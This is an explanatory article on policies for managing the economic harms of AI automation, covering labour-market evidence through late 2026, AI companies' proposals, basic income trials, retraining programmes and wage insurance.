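# Policies for managing the economic harms of AI automation

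## The question asked in 2015 and the answers on offer in 2026

Automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do, tends to make a country richer on average but can leave particular people worse off. Two harms dominate the debate. One is displacement, the loss of jobs, or of demand for a kind of work, to automation. The other is a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The main proposals are to pay everyone an income, to help displaced workers into new jobs, or to tax automation and share out the profits. All of them are older than the current generation of AI. Most of the detailed proposals, and nearly all the statistics in this section, come from the United States.

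### The 2015 agenda

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on making AI beneficial, published a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference that year. Two AI researchers and a physicist wrote the list, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Most of it covers technical matters such as verification and security, but economics comes first, and one of the economic questions it lists is "What policies could help increasingly automated societies flourish?"

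The 2015 paper called for research on the pros and cons of educational reform, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects that need many workers, and changes to minimum wage law, the tax structure and the social safety net. It also cited work by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on ways to encourage labour-intensive industries and use wealth generated by AI to support underemployed people. It called for empirical and theoretical work on basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no means test or work requirement.

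The same item contains a second question, which gets less attention: if people no longer need to work for economic security, what determines whether they live well? Russell and colleagues gave examples of such groups, from aristocrats in antiquity to many present-day citizens of Qatar. They also warned that unemployment is not the same as leisure, because it is associated with unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. Cash payments can replace lost wages but may do nothing about these other harms.

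The paper does not mention the robot tax or the windfall clause, two ideas that are now prominent. A robot tax is any tax on the use or purchase of machines or software that replace workers. A windfall clause is an AI company's binding promise, made in advance, to give away a share of its profits above a very high threshold. The paper's term "tax structure" is broad enough to include a robot tax, though, and its remark about AI-generated wealth is in the spirit of both ideas.

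A companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, breaks the economics into smaller questions: how long workers displaced by earlier machines took to find new jobs, whether there is reason to expect AI to break with that record, and whether the automation of an industry could be predicted 20 years ahead, six months ahead, or not at all. On life without work, the survey cites a finding that working conspicuously long hours raises a person's perceived status in the United States and lowers it in Europe, which suggests that how miserable people are without a job depends partly on local custom. The economics part of the survey never mentions basic income.

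### What the statistics can and cannot attribute to AI

Eleven years on, the US unemployment rate shows little sign of mass displacement. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen 3% over the year while inflation was 3.7%, so average hourly pay bought less than it had a year earlier.

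The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, and those who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Counting that missing million as jobseekers, in a workforce of roughly 170 million, would put the rate near 4.6%, which is higher but hardly alarming. The figure also does not show why they left. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, interprets the same numbers as a shortage of workers, which is nearly the opposite of displacement.

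The best-known estimate of the damage is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit for workers facing AI. If white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–19 growth path, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs instead of about 31.9 million. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

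That 1.5 million includes the effects of anything that pushed white-collar hiring off its previous path. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year, so the early part of the decline is hard to attribute to AI.

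The same report also found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely moved in the broader economy. This comparison accounts for anything that reduced entry-level hiring everywhere, but not for the possibility that the heavy users of AI, including technology companies, were also the ones that over-hired in 2021.

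Payroll records allow a tighter comparison between people of different ages in the same occupation. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes work by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, which found that in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as customer service, employment of young workers fell after late 2022 while employment of older workers held steady or grew. A slump across the whole occupation would not produce that pattern, but a hiring freeze would, because it shuts out newcomers. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that computer science graduates in particular face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

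By contrast, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the US stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, a result they summarised for Brookings. The two findings are compatible because new entrants are a small part of the workforce, and a squeeze on them takes years to change the overall mix. The Yale data also stop in 2025, before AI systems could do much of what they do now.

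Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI shifting income from workers to owners would be expected to produce this result, but the US labour share has drifted down since about 2000 and was already heading to roughly this level. If software were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be surging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found it only 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its recent range. This is decent evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence about any one group, because beginners in a few occupations account for too few hours to move a national average.

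Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that existing federal sources cannot yet settle whether, or how, AI is changing the US labour market. Federal surveys often record only whether firms use AI, and do not connect this to what happened to the firms' workers. The evidence as a whole fits a real squeeze on entry-level office work in which AI plays some part. Nobody can say how large that part is, though better data would help.

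Another reason for caution about the 1.5 million estimate is that RAISE US, which produced it, also campaigns for help for displaced workers. That gives the group a reason to find them, though it does not make the estimate wrong. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) includes a call for new corporate incentives to retrain workers. The group has since announced a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to promote state policy on AI.

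### Why size and duration divide the proposals

Most of the disagreement over policy stems from uncertainty about how many people AI will displace and for how long. If the number is modest and other jobs are available, displaced workers need temporary help, such as training or a short-term payment, and a permanent income for the whole population is an expensive way to provide it. If the number is large but the disruption passes, the help can still be temporary but must reach many more people. If demand for human work falls permanently, retraining won't lead to jobs. Income would then have to come from the owners of machines, and so would much of the tax revenue, since governments now rely heavily on taxing wages.

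Forecasts do not settle which case applies. The consultancy McKinsey expects the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation (6 to 16 million, depending on the pace of adoption). They also expect more than 70% of the shrinking employment to be in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, in office support, retail and transport, whereas the evidence on graduates raises concern about a different group.

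People who expect jobs to remain tend to prioritise employment. In an essay summarised by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues for keeping full employment instead of relying on cash to compensate people for lost jobs. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, start instead from a scenario in which AI can do most jobs. They add that even if many well-paid jobs survive, a larger share of income going to capital would greatly increase inequality. Sperling's plan alone would not fix that inequality.

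### Two assessments from AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built this uncertainty into its proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, summarises a framework for the US government with different measures for unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10%, and at unprecedented levels. Better labour statistics and a faster benefits system come first because Anthropic considers them worth having in every case. An earlier list of Anthropic's policy ideas was also sorted by severity.

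At about 5%, Anthropic proposes training grants, looser occupational licensing, incentives for firms to keep and redeploy staff, and wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would also open existing investment accounts, now limited to index funds, to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. The description fits the children's accounts that Congress created in 2025. At 10%, the priority becomes expanded unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit sectors, relief for basic needs, and possibly incentives for firms to spread displacement over time. Beyond that, Anthropic expects a large share of the workforce to need lasting income replacement rather than temporary help. It mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds whose returns can go to the public) and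 equity-sharing, all of which would need new tax revenue. Anthropic says it is least sure about this last stage.

US unemployment reached the 10% threshold in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and the 5% threshold is unremarkable by historical standards. At 4.0%, the country in December 2026 is below even the mildest scenario, yet young office workers may already be in trouble. Anthropic calls high unemployment the strongest single signal, but it also tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. The November figures are a good reason to take those other measures seriously.

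Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific about taxes. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, he warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and suggested a "token tax" on the use of AI models, of perhaps 3% of the revenue. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. A year and a half after his forecast, unemployment has not risen, though the five-year end of his range extends to 2030.

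Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an assessment of 24 interventions in 2026 and favoured a negative income tax, a guaranteed payment that shrinks as a person earns more. Comparing so many options is useful, and close to what Russell and colleagues had asked for. But AI agents produced the scores through an automated multi-agent method, which limits what the ranking can prove. Agents trained on the same literature will share its gaps and fashions, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among economists who reached their views separately. Scoring also cannot replace trials that nobody has run. The result is best read as an organised summary of existing opinion, and different criteria or weights could well produce a different winner.

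Both companies also have a financial stake in which policies are adopted. A tax on AI use would cost them directly, unlike income support paid from general revenue. Letting public investment accounts hold AI shares would create new buyers for them. Not all of Anthropic's proposals serve its interests. It accepts that new taxes may be necessary, says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and has committed $200 million to research, including trials of public policies. But whoever funds the trials has some say in which policies are tested. RAISE US has the same problem, since its backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It has partly addressed this by keeping corporate money out of its policy lab, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026).

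### What governments have enacted

Very little of this is law. In June, Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) said the US was rushing ahead without much of a plan for job losses. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) was still arguing that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to enact help. The activity is in pilot programs. RAISE US plans to test wage insurance and incentives to retrain workers instead of laying them off, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

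No government elsewhere appears to have passed a major income programme or tax designed to address displacement by AI. The nearest precedents are South Korea's 2017 reduction of a tax break for automation equipment and the Marshall Islands' regular payments to all citizens, which began in 2025 to ease the cost of living. In Washington, the main obstacle is now time. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills on AI taxes and public ownership that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

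## Paying everyone an income

A basic income would reach displaced workers without anyone having to determine who lost a job to automation. Its best-known philosophical defence, Philippe Van Parijs's *Real Freedom for All* (1995), is mainly about freedom rather than automation. Van Parijs distinguishes formal freedom, which a person has when nobody stops her from doing something, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do it. Someone who cannot afford to turn down a bad job is free to refuse it only in the formal sense. Van Parijs thinks a just society gives as much real freedom as possible to the people who have the least of it, and concludes that it should pay everyone the highest unconditional income it can sustain.

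An obvious objection is that workers would be supporting people who choose not to work. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should support themselves. Van Parijs replies that much of what workers earn does not come from their own effort. Some of it comes from natural resources and inherited technology, and some from the luck of having a good job when good jobs are scarce. Surfers who give up their claim to such a job leave more for everyone else, who therefore owe them something. The strength of this argument depends on how much of a typical wage is unearned, which is hard to estimate. Automation would strengthen it, because people who don't work would rely less on other people's labour as machines produced more.

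A newer argument starts from the loss of jobs. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, repeats the futurist Martin Ford's version: if jobs stop providing consumers with purchasing power, something else must, or demand will collapse. The claim about demand is the weakest part, since the owners of AI companies also spend and invest, and governments have other ways to support spending. But even if demand held up, people with no wages and no shares would have no claim on what the machines produced, so something would still have to replace wages. The argument does not show that the replacement has to be cash for everybody. It could be public jobs, or a share in what AI produces, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed. The argument also applies only once jobs disappear, whereas Van Parijs's case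 would hold even if AI stopped advancing.

### How the payment works and what it costs

A negative income tax, the option that Google DeepMind's assessment favoured, has much the same effect as a basic income, but the payment shrinks as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a person with no earnings receives the full $12,000. Each dollar earned reduces the payment by 50 cents, so it reaches zero at the break-even point of $24,000 in earnings. The table compares this with a basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50% tax on all earnings.

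| Yearly earnings | Negative income tax payment | Total income with that payment | Basic income minus the 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 | +$7,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 | $0 |
| $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 | −$12,000 |

Up to the break-even point, a basic income and a negative income tax leave people with the same amount of money. Above it, they differ only because this example includes funding for the basic income but not for the negative income tax. In practice, a basic income arrives every month regardless of earnings, but a negative income tax requires the tax authority to know what people are earning, so someone who loses a job in March may have to wait for the authority to register the change.

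Paying $1,000 a month to each of the about 270 million American adults would have a gross cost of roughly $3.2 trillion a year, close to half of all federal spending in 2025. Most of those adults would also pay tax towards it, however, and for many of them the tax would largely cancel out the payment.

In a country of three people who earn nothing, $24,000 and $48,000, a basic income of $12,000 each would cost $36,000, and a 50% tax on earnings would raise the same amount. The middle earner would pay $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back. Overall, $12,000 would move from the highest earner to the person with no earnings, so the net cost would be a third of the gross cost. In 2017, Karl Widerquist did this calculation for the United States, using a basic income of $12,000 for each adult and $6,000 for each child. He put the net cost at $539 billion a year, about a sixth of the gross cost.

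Net cost is the better guide to how much some people would give up for others, but it doesn't show how much the tax weakens the incentive to work. People in the example keep only half of each extra dollar they earn, before paying taxes for schools, defence and other public spending. This encourages them to work less, which economists call a substitution effect. It is separate from the income effect, in which people work less because having more money lets them afford more time off. Taxing AI profits instead of wages would avoid some of the substitution effect, if the profits were large enough.

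The US government ran four randomised trials of a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980. Dropouts and inaccurate income reports weakened the trials, and participants had a motive to underreport because a lower income meant a larger payment. Most recent trials instead test a guaranteed income, a regular unconditional payment to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. The payment does not shrink as recipients earn more, so these trials measure only the income effect.

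### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the most informative American trial, which Altman partly funded. A lottery assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month, from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised them in September 2025, mostly making them less favourable.

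In the revision, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, excluding the payments. They were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. In 2024, Vivalt and colleagues had estimated reductions of $1,500 in annual income, 2.0 percentage points in employment and 1.3 to 1.4 hours of work a week.

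Most of the change in the employment figure seems to come from combining people's survey answers with the records that employers file with the states. Surveys alone still show a fall of 2.2 points, while the records alone show 6.6. The records miss gig work, but recipients did not report moving into it enough to explain the gap. The combined figure is probably closer to the truth than the old one, though its margin of error runs from under one point to about seven. People still cite the 2024 numbers, and Mureithi quoted the old range for hours worked in November 2026.

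Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group. For each of those dollars, they gave up about 16 cents of their own income, and their households as a whole gave up about 29 cents. Recipients did not leave work in large numbers. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, as the pandemic eased, the share with jobs rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group.

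Supporters had hoped that people who worked less would do something else of value. *Addressing Misconceptions in 2024 Guaranteed Income Research*, by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, attributes the drop in work to parents caring for children and young people studying. The time diaries that participants kept on their phones do not support the childcare explanation. Vivalt and colleagues found that the time went mainly to leisure, and they can rule out even small increases in childcare. People without children also lost more income than parents did. The evidence for studying is slightly stronger, since participants in their twenties may have got more education, but the effect is not statistically significant.

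Recipients did not find better jobs either, and the data rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. The researchers had asked economists to predict the results. The 43 who answered the employment questions were roughly right about how much less people would work, but they wrongly expected wages and college enrolment to rise. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year but returned to the control group's level in the second.

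### The trial in Germany

A German trial had a much better result for well-being. The association Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021, funded by about 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received no monthly payments. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile. A combined index of mental health and well-being was almost as high 18 months after the payments ended as during them, although the extra satisfaction with income had faded.

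*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether recipients had jobs, a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time hours, and slightly more training. Headlines tend to overstate this result. The study had only 107 recipients, about 94% of whom had paid work at the start, so chance could move the employment rate by four or five percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a fall as large as the American one.

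The two sets of participants were similar in age but had little else in common. The Germans all lived alone when they joined, took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and were not receiving benefits for long-term unemployment. They worked 38 hours a week on average. The Americans were poorer, and only 58% had a job at the start. They lived in households of three on average, so $1,000 came to about $330 per person, and more than half of the households included children.

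Bohmann and colleagues think the Germans gained more because each had full control of the money, and because they also had the country's health insurance and a stronger safety net. That would explain why the poorer Americans gained less, even though one might expect money to matter more to people who have little. Savings may also account for part of the Germans' lasting satisfaction. They saved about a third of the payments, which would come to about €14,000 over three years, while the Americans saved almost nothing.

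The German results on well-being also rest on self-reports from people who knew which group they were in. Two million people had applied, and about half of the final sample already favoured a basic income, so some in the control group must have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues checked whether this disappointment could explain the results and consider it unlikely.

### Finland and Alaska

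Neither group looked much like people whom AI has put out of work. Participants in Finland's 2017–18 trial came closer, because all 2,000 were unemployed when it began. The state replaced their basic unemployment benefit with about the same amount, €560 a month, but they no longer had to look for work and could keep the money if they found a job. Their income therefore hardly changed unless they started working. The trial tested the effect of dropping the conditions and improving the reward for working, which is nearly the opposite of the American design.

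Employment did not change detectably in the first year, even though taking a full-time job had become much more worthwhile. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In a survey that fewer than a third of recipients answered, they rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for the control group. The Finnish results suggest that removing the duty to search for work does not stop unemployed people from finding it, but give little support to the idea that benefit rules had kept them out of work.

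Alaska has the only long-running American payment that is permanent and close to universal. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from an oil-revenue fund to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review of the American evidence, describes two studies of the dividend's effect on work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found an effect of about zero on labour supply, while Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that people worked somewhat less, with the largest reduction among married women.

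Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less. A trial that pays a few hundred people scattered across a city could not detect this effect. But the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or $134 a month, which is too little to live on. Alaska is good evidence that a small permanent payment does little harm to employment, but it cannot show what $1,000 a month would do.

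### Why the small pilots look better

Between 2017 and 2025, American cities, charities and researchers started at least 122 guaranteed income pilots, which have paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that only 30 of these were randomised and had published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points across those 30 pilots, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four that paid at least 500 people.

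The first average counts every pilot equally, so one with 100 recipients has the same weight as Los Angeles's with 3,202. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and in groups that small, a few people finding or losing work can change the result a lot. The effects range from a 19-point fall to a 20-point rise. Many pilots also lost track of participants (37% on average), and those who kept answering surveys may have been doing better than those who stopped.

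Weighting the effects that Corinth and Mayhew list by each pilot's number of recipients turns the 0.8-point rise into a fall of about 0.4 points. This figure still depends heavily on a pilot for homeless people in Denver, which had the 20-point rise. Without it, the fall is about 1.2 points.

Large pilots aren't always reliable either. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its original sample, and the four large results range from almost no change in employment in Chelsea, Massachusetts, to a fall of five percentage points in Compton, California. The OpenResearch trial deserves the most weight because it kept nearly all its participants and could check their answers against employers' records. Overall, the American evidence best supports a modest fall in employment, which matches most earlier research on extra income. The Economic Security Project is more optimistic in *Cash Works. So Do Its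 Recipients*, which cites nine pilots with better full-time employment among recipients, but results vary so much among small pilots that it is not hard to find nine encouraging ones.

### From the trials to an economy with fewer jobs

All of these payments differ from a national basic income in the age of AI, which could reduce work by more or less than they did. Most of the payments were temporary. Few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month, so a permanent income might reduce work by more. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study in which American lottery winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, although that figure depends on an assumption about how quickly winners spend their prize. But a temporary payment also gives people a reason to take time off while it lasts, which would make the trials overstate the long-run effect.

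The trial payments also went to too few people to change rents, wages or the general view of people who don't work. Donors or governments funded them, so nobody in the trials faced anything like the 50% tax in the example above. A national scheme funded from wages would add the substitution effect to the income effect, and work would probably fall more than it did in Texas and Illinois. The trials did not test this combined effect, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for introducing a basic income now.

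If AI does remove most jobs, though, the payment's effect on work matters less. When there are more applicants than vacancies, a person who works less leaves an opening for somebody else, so the economy loses little. The main question becomes whether people can live well on the payment, which the trials were not designed to test because they supplemented other income. A displaced accountant would have to live on the money, and $12,000 a year is below the official poverty line for a single American.

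Even the German result is less reassuring about automation than it looks, because nearly all the recipients had jobs. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the gains, since a job provides structure, company and status as well as pay. Researchers have begun to test guaranteed work as well as cash, and EconfIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) covers both. But no trial has paid a basic income to a community where most jobs had disappeared.

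### Does a basic income breed dependence?

The most common objection is that people who can count on a payment will stop supporting themselves. *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth and Bandoch, 2026) argues that a universal payment would weaken the incentive to work, hold back upward mobility, cost trillions of dollars a year and reignite inflation. The effect on inflation depends on how the payment is funded. A payment covered by taxes mostly moves spending from some people to others, while one covered by borrowing adds to total spending and could well push up prices.

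The OpenResearch trial gives some support to the objection that paying everyone an income creates dependence. Recipients worked less than the control group, and the gap grew during the study. Their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. They also did not gain skills or better jobs that might make up for the lost work later. Over 20 years, losing a little experience each year could lower a person's wage, which would make work even less attractive.

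Working an hour or two less a week should count as dependence only if people lose the ability or the will to go back, and there is little sign of that. Recipients did more to look for work in the final year, and by the time the payments stopped, the gap in work had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Existing American benefits arguably create more dependence, because many of them penalise work directly by shrinking as people earn more.

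Some supporters go further and reject the test. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, says that nobody expects other social programmes to pay for themselves, and that the case for cash should not rest on claims of extraordinary results. Vivalt and colleagues add that recipients chose the extra time off over the extra pay, so they evidently valued it highly. That is a fair reply if the aim is to make poor people better off, but it won't persuade taxpayers who agreed to support people in need and are now paying for leisure.

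A basic income can also create political dependence, which no trial can measure. Workers can strike or change employers, but people who live on a public payment have little leverage except their votes. Mureithi, who favours a basic income, worries that technology companies could use one to buy acceptance of automation while keeping ownership of the machines. Even a payment that every voter receives can be cut. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have repeatedly set the state's dividend below what the original formula would pay and used the money to balance the budget.

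## Helping displaced workers into new jobs

Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, opposes basic income because she thinks "a job is so much more than a paycheck". In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she says work also provides dignity, purpose and community. She lists shortages of doctors, nurses, teachers and tradespeople, and asks why a country with so much left to do would let most people stay at home on a government cheque. People who share her view expect new jobs to appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and think the harm comes from the move between the old job and the new one.

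Operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women until about 1920, when AT&T began installing mechanical switches in city after city. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later cohorts of young women were no less likely to work, because they took other jobs, such as secretarial and restaurant work. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who had one were more often in lower-paid work.

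The transition can also take years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. About five years later, these workers still earned around 25% less than they would have without the layoffs.

In its launch statement for RAISE US, the Rockefeller Foundation says the country spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance, but ties too little of it to results. Raimondo adds that unemployment insurance replaces only a small part of a white-collar salary, and that people lose it if they start a business or go back to school. She is broadly right, although federal law protects the benefits of people in state-approved training. Besides wage insurance, RAISE US plans to test short-time compensation, in which a firm cuts everyone's hours instead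 of laying some people off, and the state makes up part of the lost pay.

### Does retraining work?

The US government tested its general job training in a randomised trial of more than 35,000 jobseekers in 28 randomly chosen areas, reported in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get both and apply for money for training.

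One-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 (7% to 20%) over the follow-up period, according to the key findings listed with a companion report by D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015). Access to training money produced no detectable further gain within 30 months.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already concluded from the interim results that the main federal training programmes were ineffective. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training, replied that the study was not designed to judge training itself. Wilson has a point, because many people who could not get this money found other ways to train, so the group with access to it received only somewhat more training than the group without. Training also keeps people out of work for a while, and 30 months leaves little time to earn back the lost wages. Still,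 the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to put more money into the existing system.

Training for a specific industry has a better record. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight American programmes, with 6,465 participants. Most participants had low incomes and no degree. The programmes prepared them for jobs in fields where local employers were hiring, such as health care, IT and manufacturing. In the three evaluations where training lasted a year or less, people offered a place earned 14% to 39% more than the control group in the second year. Three of the four evaluations followed people for five years or more, and the gains at the last follow-up were still 12% to 34%, whereas the gains from older kinds of training had tended to fade.

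Katz and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. WorkAdvance, the programme in one of the four evaluations, more than doubled the share of people working in the target industry. Its providers taught skills that lead to a recognised certificate and used their contacts with employers to place people who might not otherwise get an interview. Employers tend to provide too little of this training because rivals can hire workers away once they are qualified.

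The providers also screened applicants, for example with reading and maths tests. Screening cannot explain the gains, because the lottery included only people who had already passed. But it means the results apply to fairly motivated people with basic skills. Two WorkAdvance providers gradually moved from placing people quickly to training them first, and their results improved, which suggests that the training itself mattered.

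WorkAdvance was cheap for what it achieved, at $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, but it may be hard to copy. Per Scholas, an experienced IT trainer in New York, raised participants' earnings by 26% in the second year, while St. Nicks Alliance, another New York provider, had little effect. Some of the largest gains also came from training for entry-level IT and business jobs that participants entered more than a decade ago. Young people now struggle to get hired for these jobs, so a new programme would probably do better to train people for health care or a skilled trade.

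Newer evidence on workers whose jobs AI could affect comes from a non-randomised study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It used records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar jobseekers who received only help with their job search. The most common jobs with high exposure to AI included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from exposed jobs by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–24 the gain was $3,000, mostly because people moved into less exposed occupations.

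In an earlier version of the study, from August 2025, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who chose more general training. For laid-off clerks and cashiers, at least, learning to work with AI seems to pay less than moving to other work.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. People who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, and matching the two groups on past earnings and education cannot fully correct for that. Only 22% of the training records in the earlier version had complete occupation codes, and the data cover just three quarters after people leave the programme. The large recent gains also came when employers were short of workers.

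*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a study on Google DeepMind's website, is less encouraging. It covers 23 million records from the same federal system and finds that participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate. Many returned to their old field, and their wage gains may just reflect recovery from an unusually bad period. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure exposure differently and because most people in the 23 million records cannot have had occupational training. The system funded only about 1.6 million spells of it between 2012 and 2023.

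### How wage insurance works

Many displaced workers find a new job without retraining, but at lower pay. Since 2002 the United States has offered wage insurance, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, to workers aged 50 or over who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. A group of workers first petitions the Labor Department, which decides whether trade caused their job losses. If a worker in the group then takes a job that pays less than the old one, and no more than $50,000 a year, the government pays half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total.

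| Old yearly pay | New yearly pay | Loss over two years | Total payment | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $38,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $80,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | 11% |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 0% |

The worker whose pay falls from $48,000 to $38,000 gets $5,000 a year and reaches the $10,000 limit exactly. The other two rows show how poorly the rules suit white-collar workers. Someone who goes from an accountant's typical salary to a care aide's would use up the $10,000 in less than six months, and a worker whose new job pays $60,000 would get nothing.

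In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive measured the programme's effect by comparing otherwise similar people who lost jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for claiming. In the first two years, those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, a gain of 26%, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The economists calculated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. This is strong evidence, but it comes from people of about 50 who had lost trade-exposed jobs, often in factories, and who could find other work.

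Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wider versions of this insurance for two decades. In Brookings' *Insuring America’s Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), he and two colleagues proposed covering permanently displaced full-time workers, whatever the cause. The insurance would pay half the loss, up to $10,000 a year for two years, and cost about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion in today's money. Litan presented the idea in 2016 as a potentially bipartisan way to help the middle class and keep people in the labour force (Brookings, 2016). In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) argues for insuring workers against disruption by AI.

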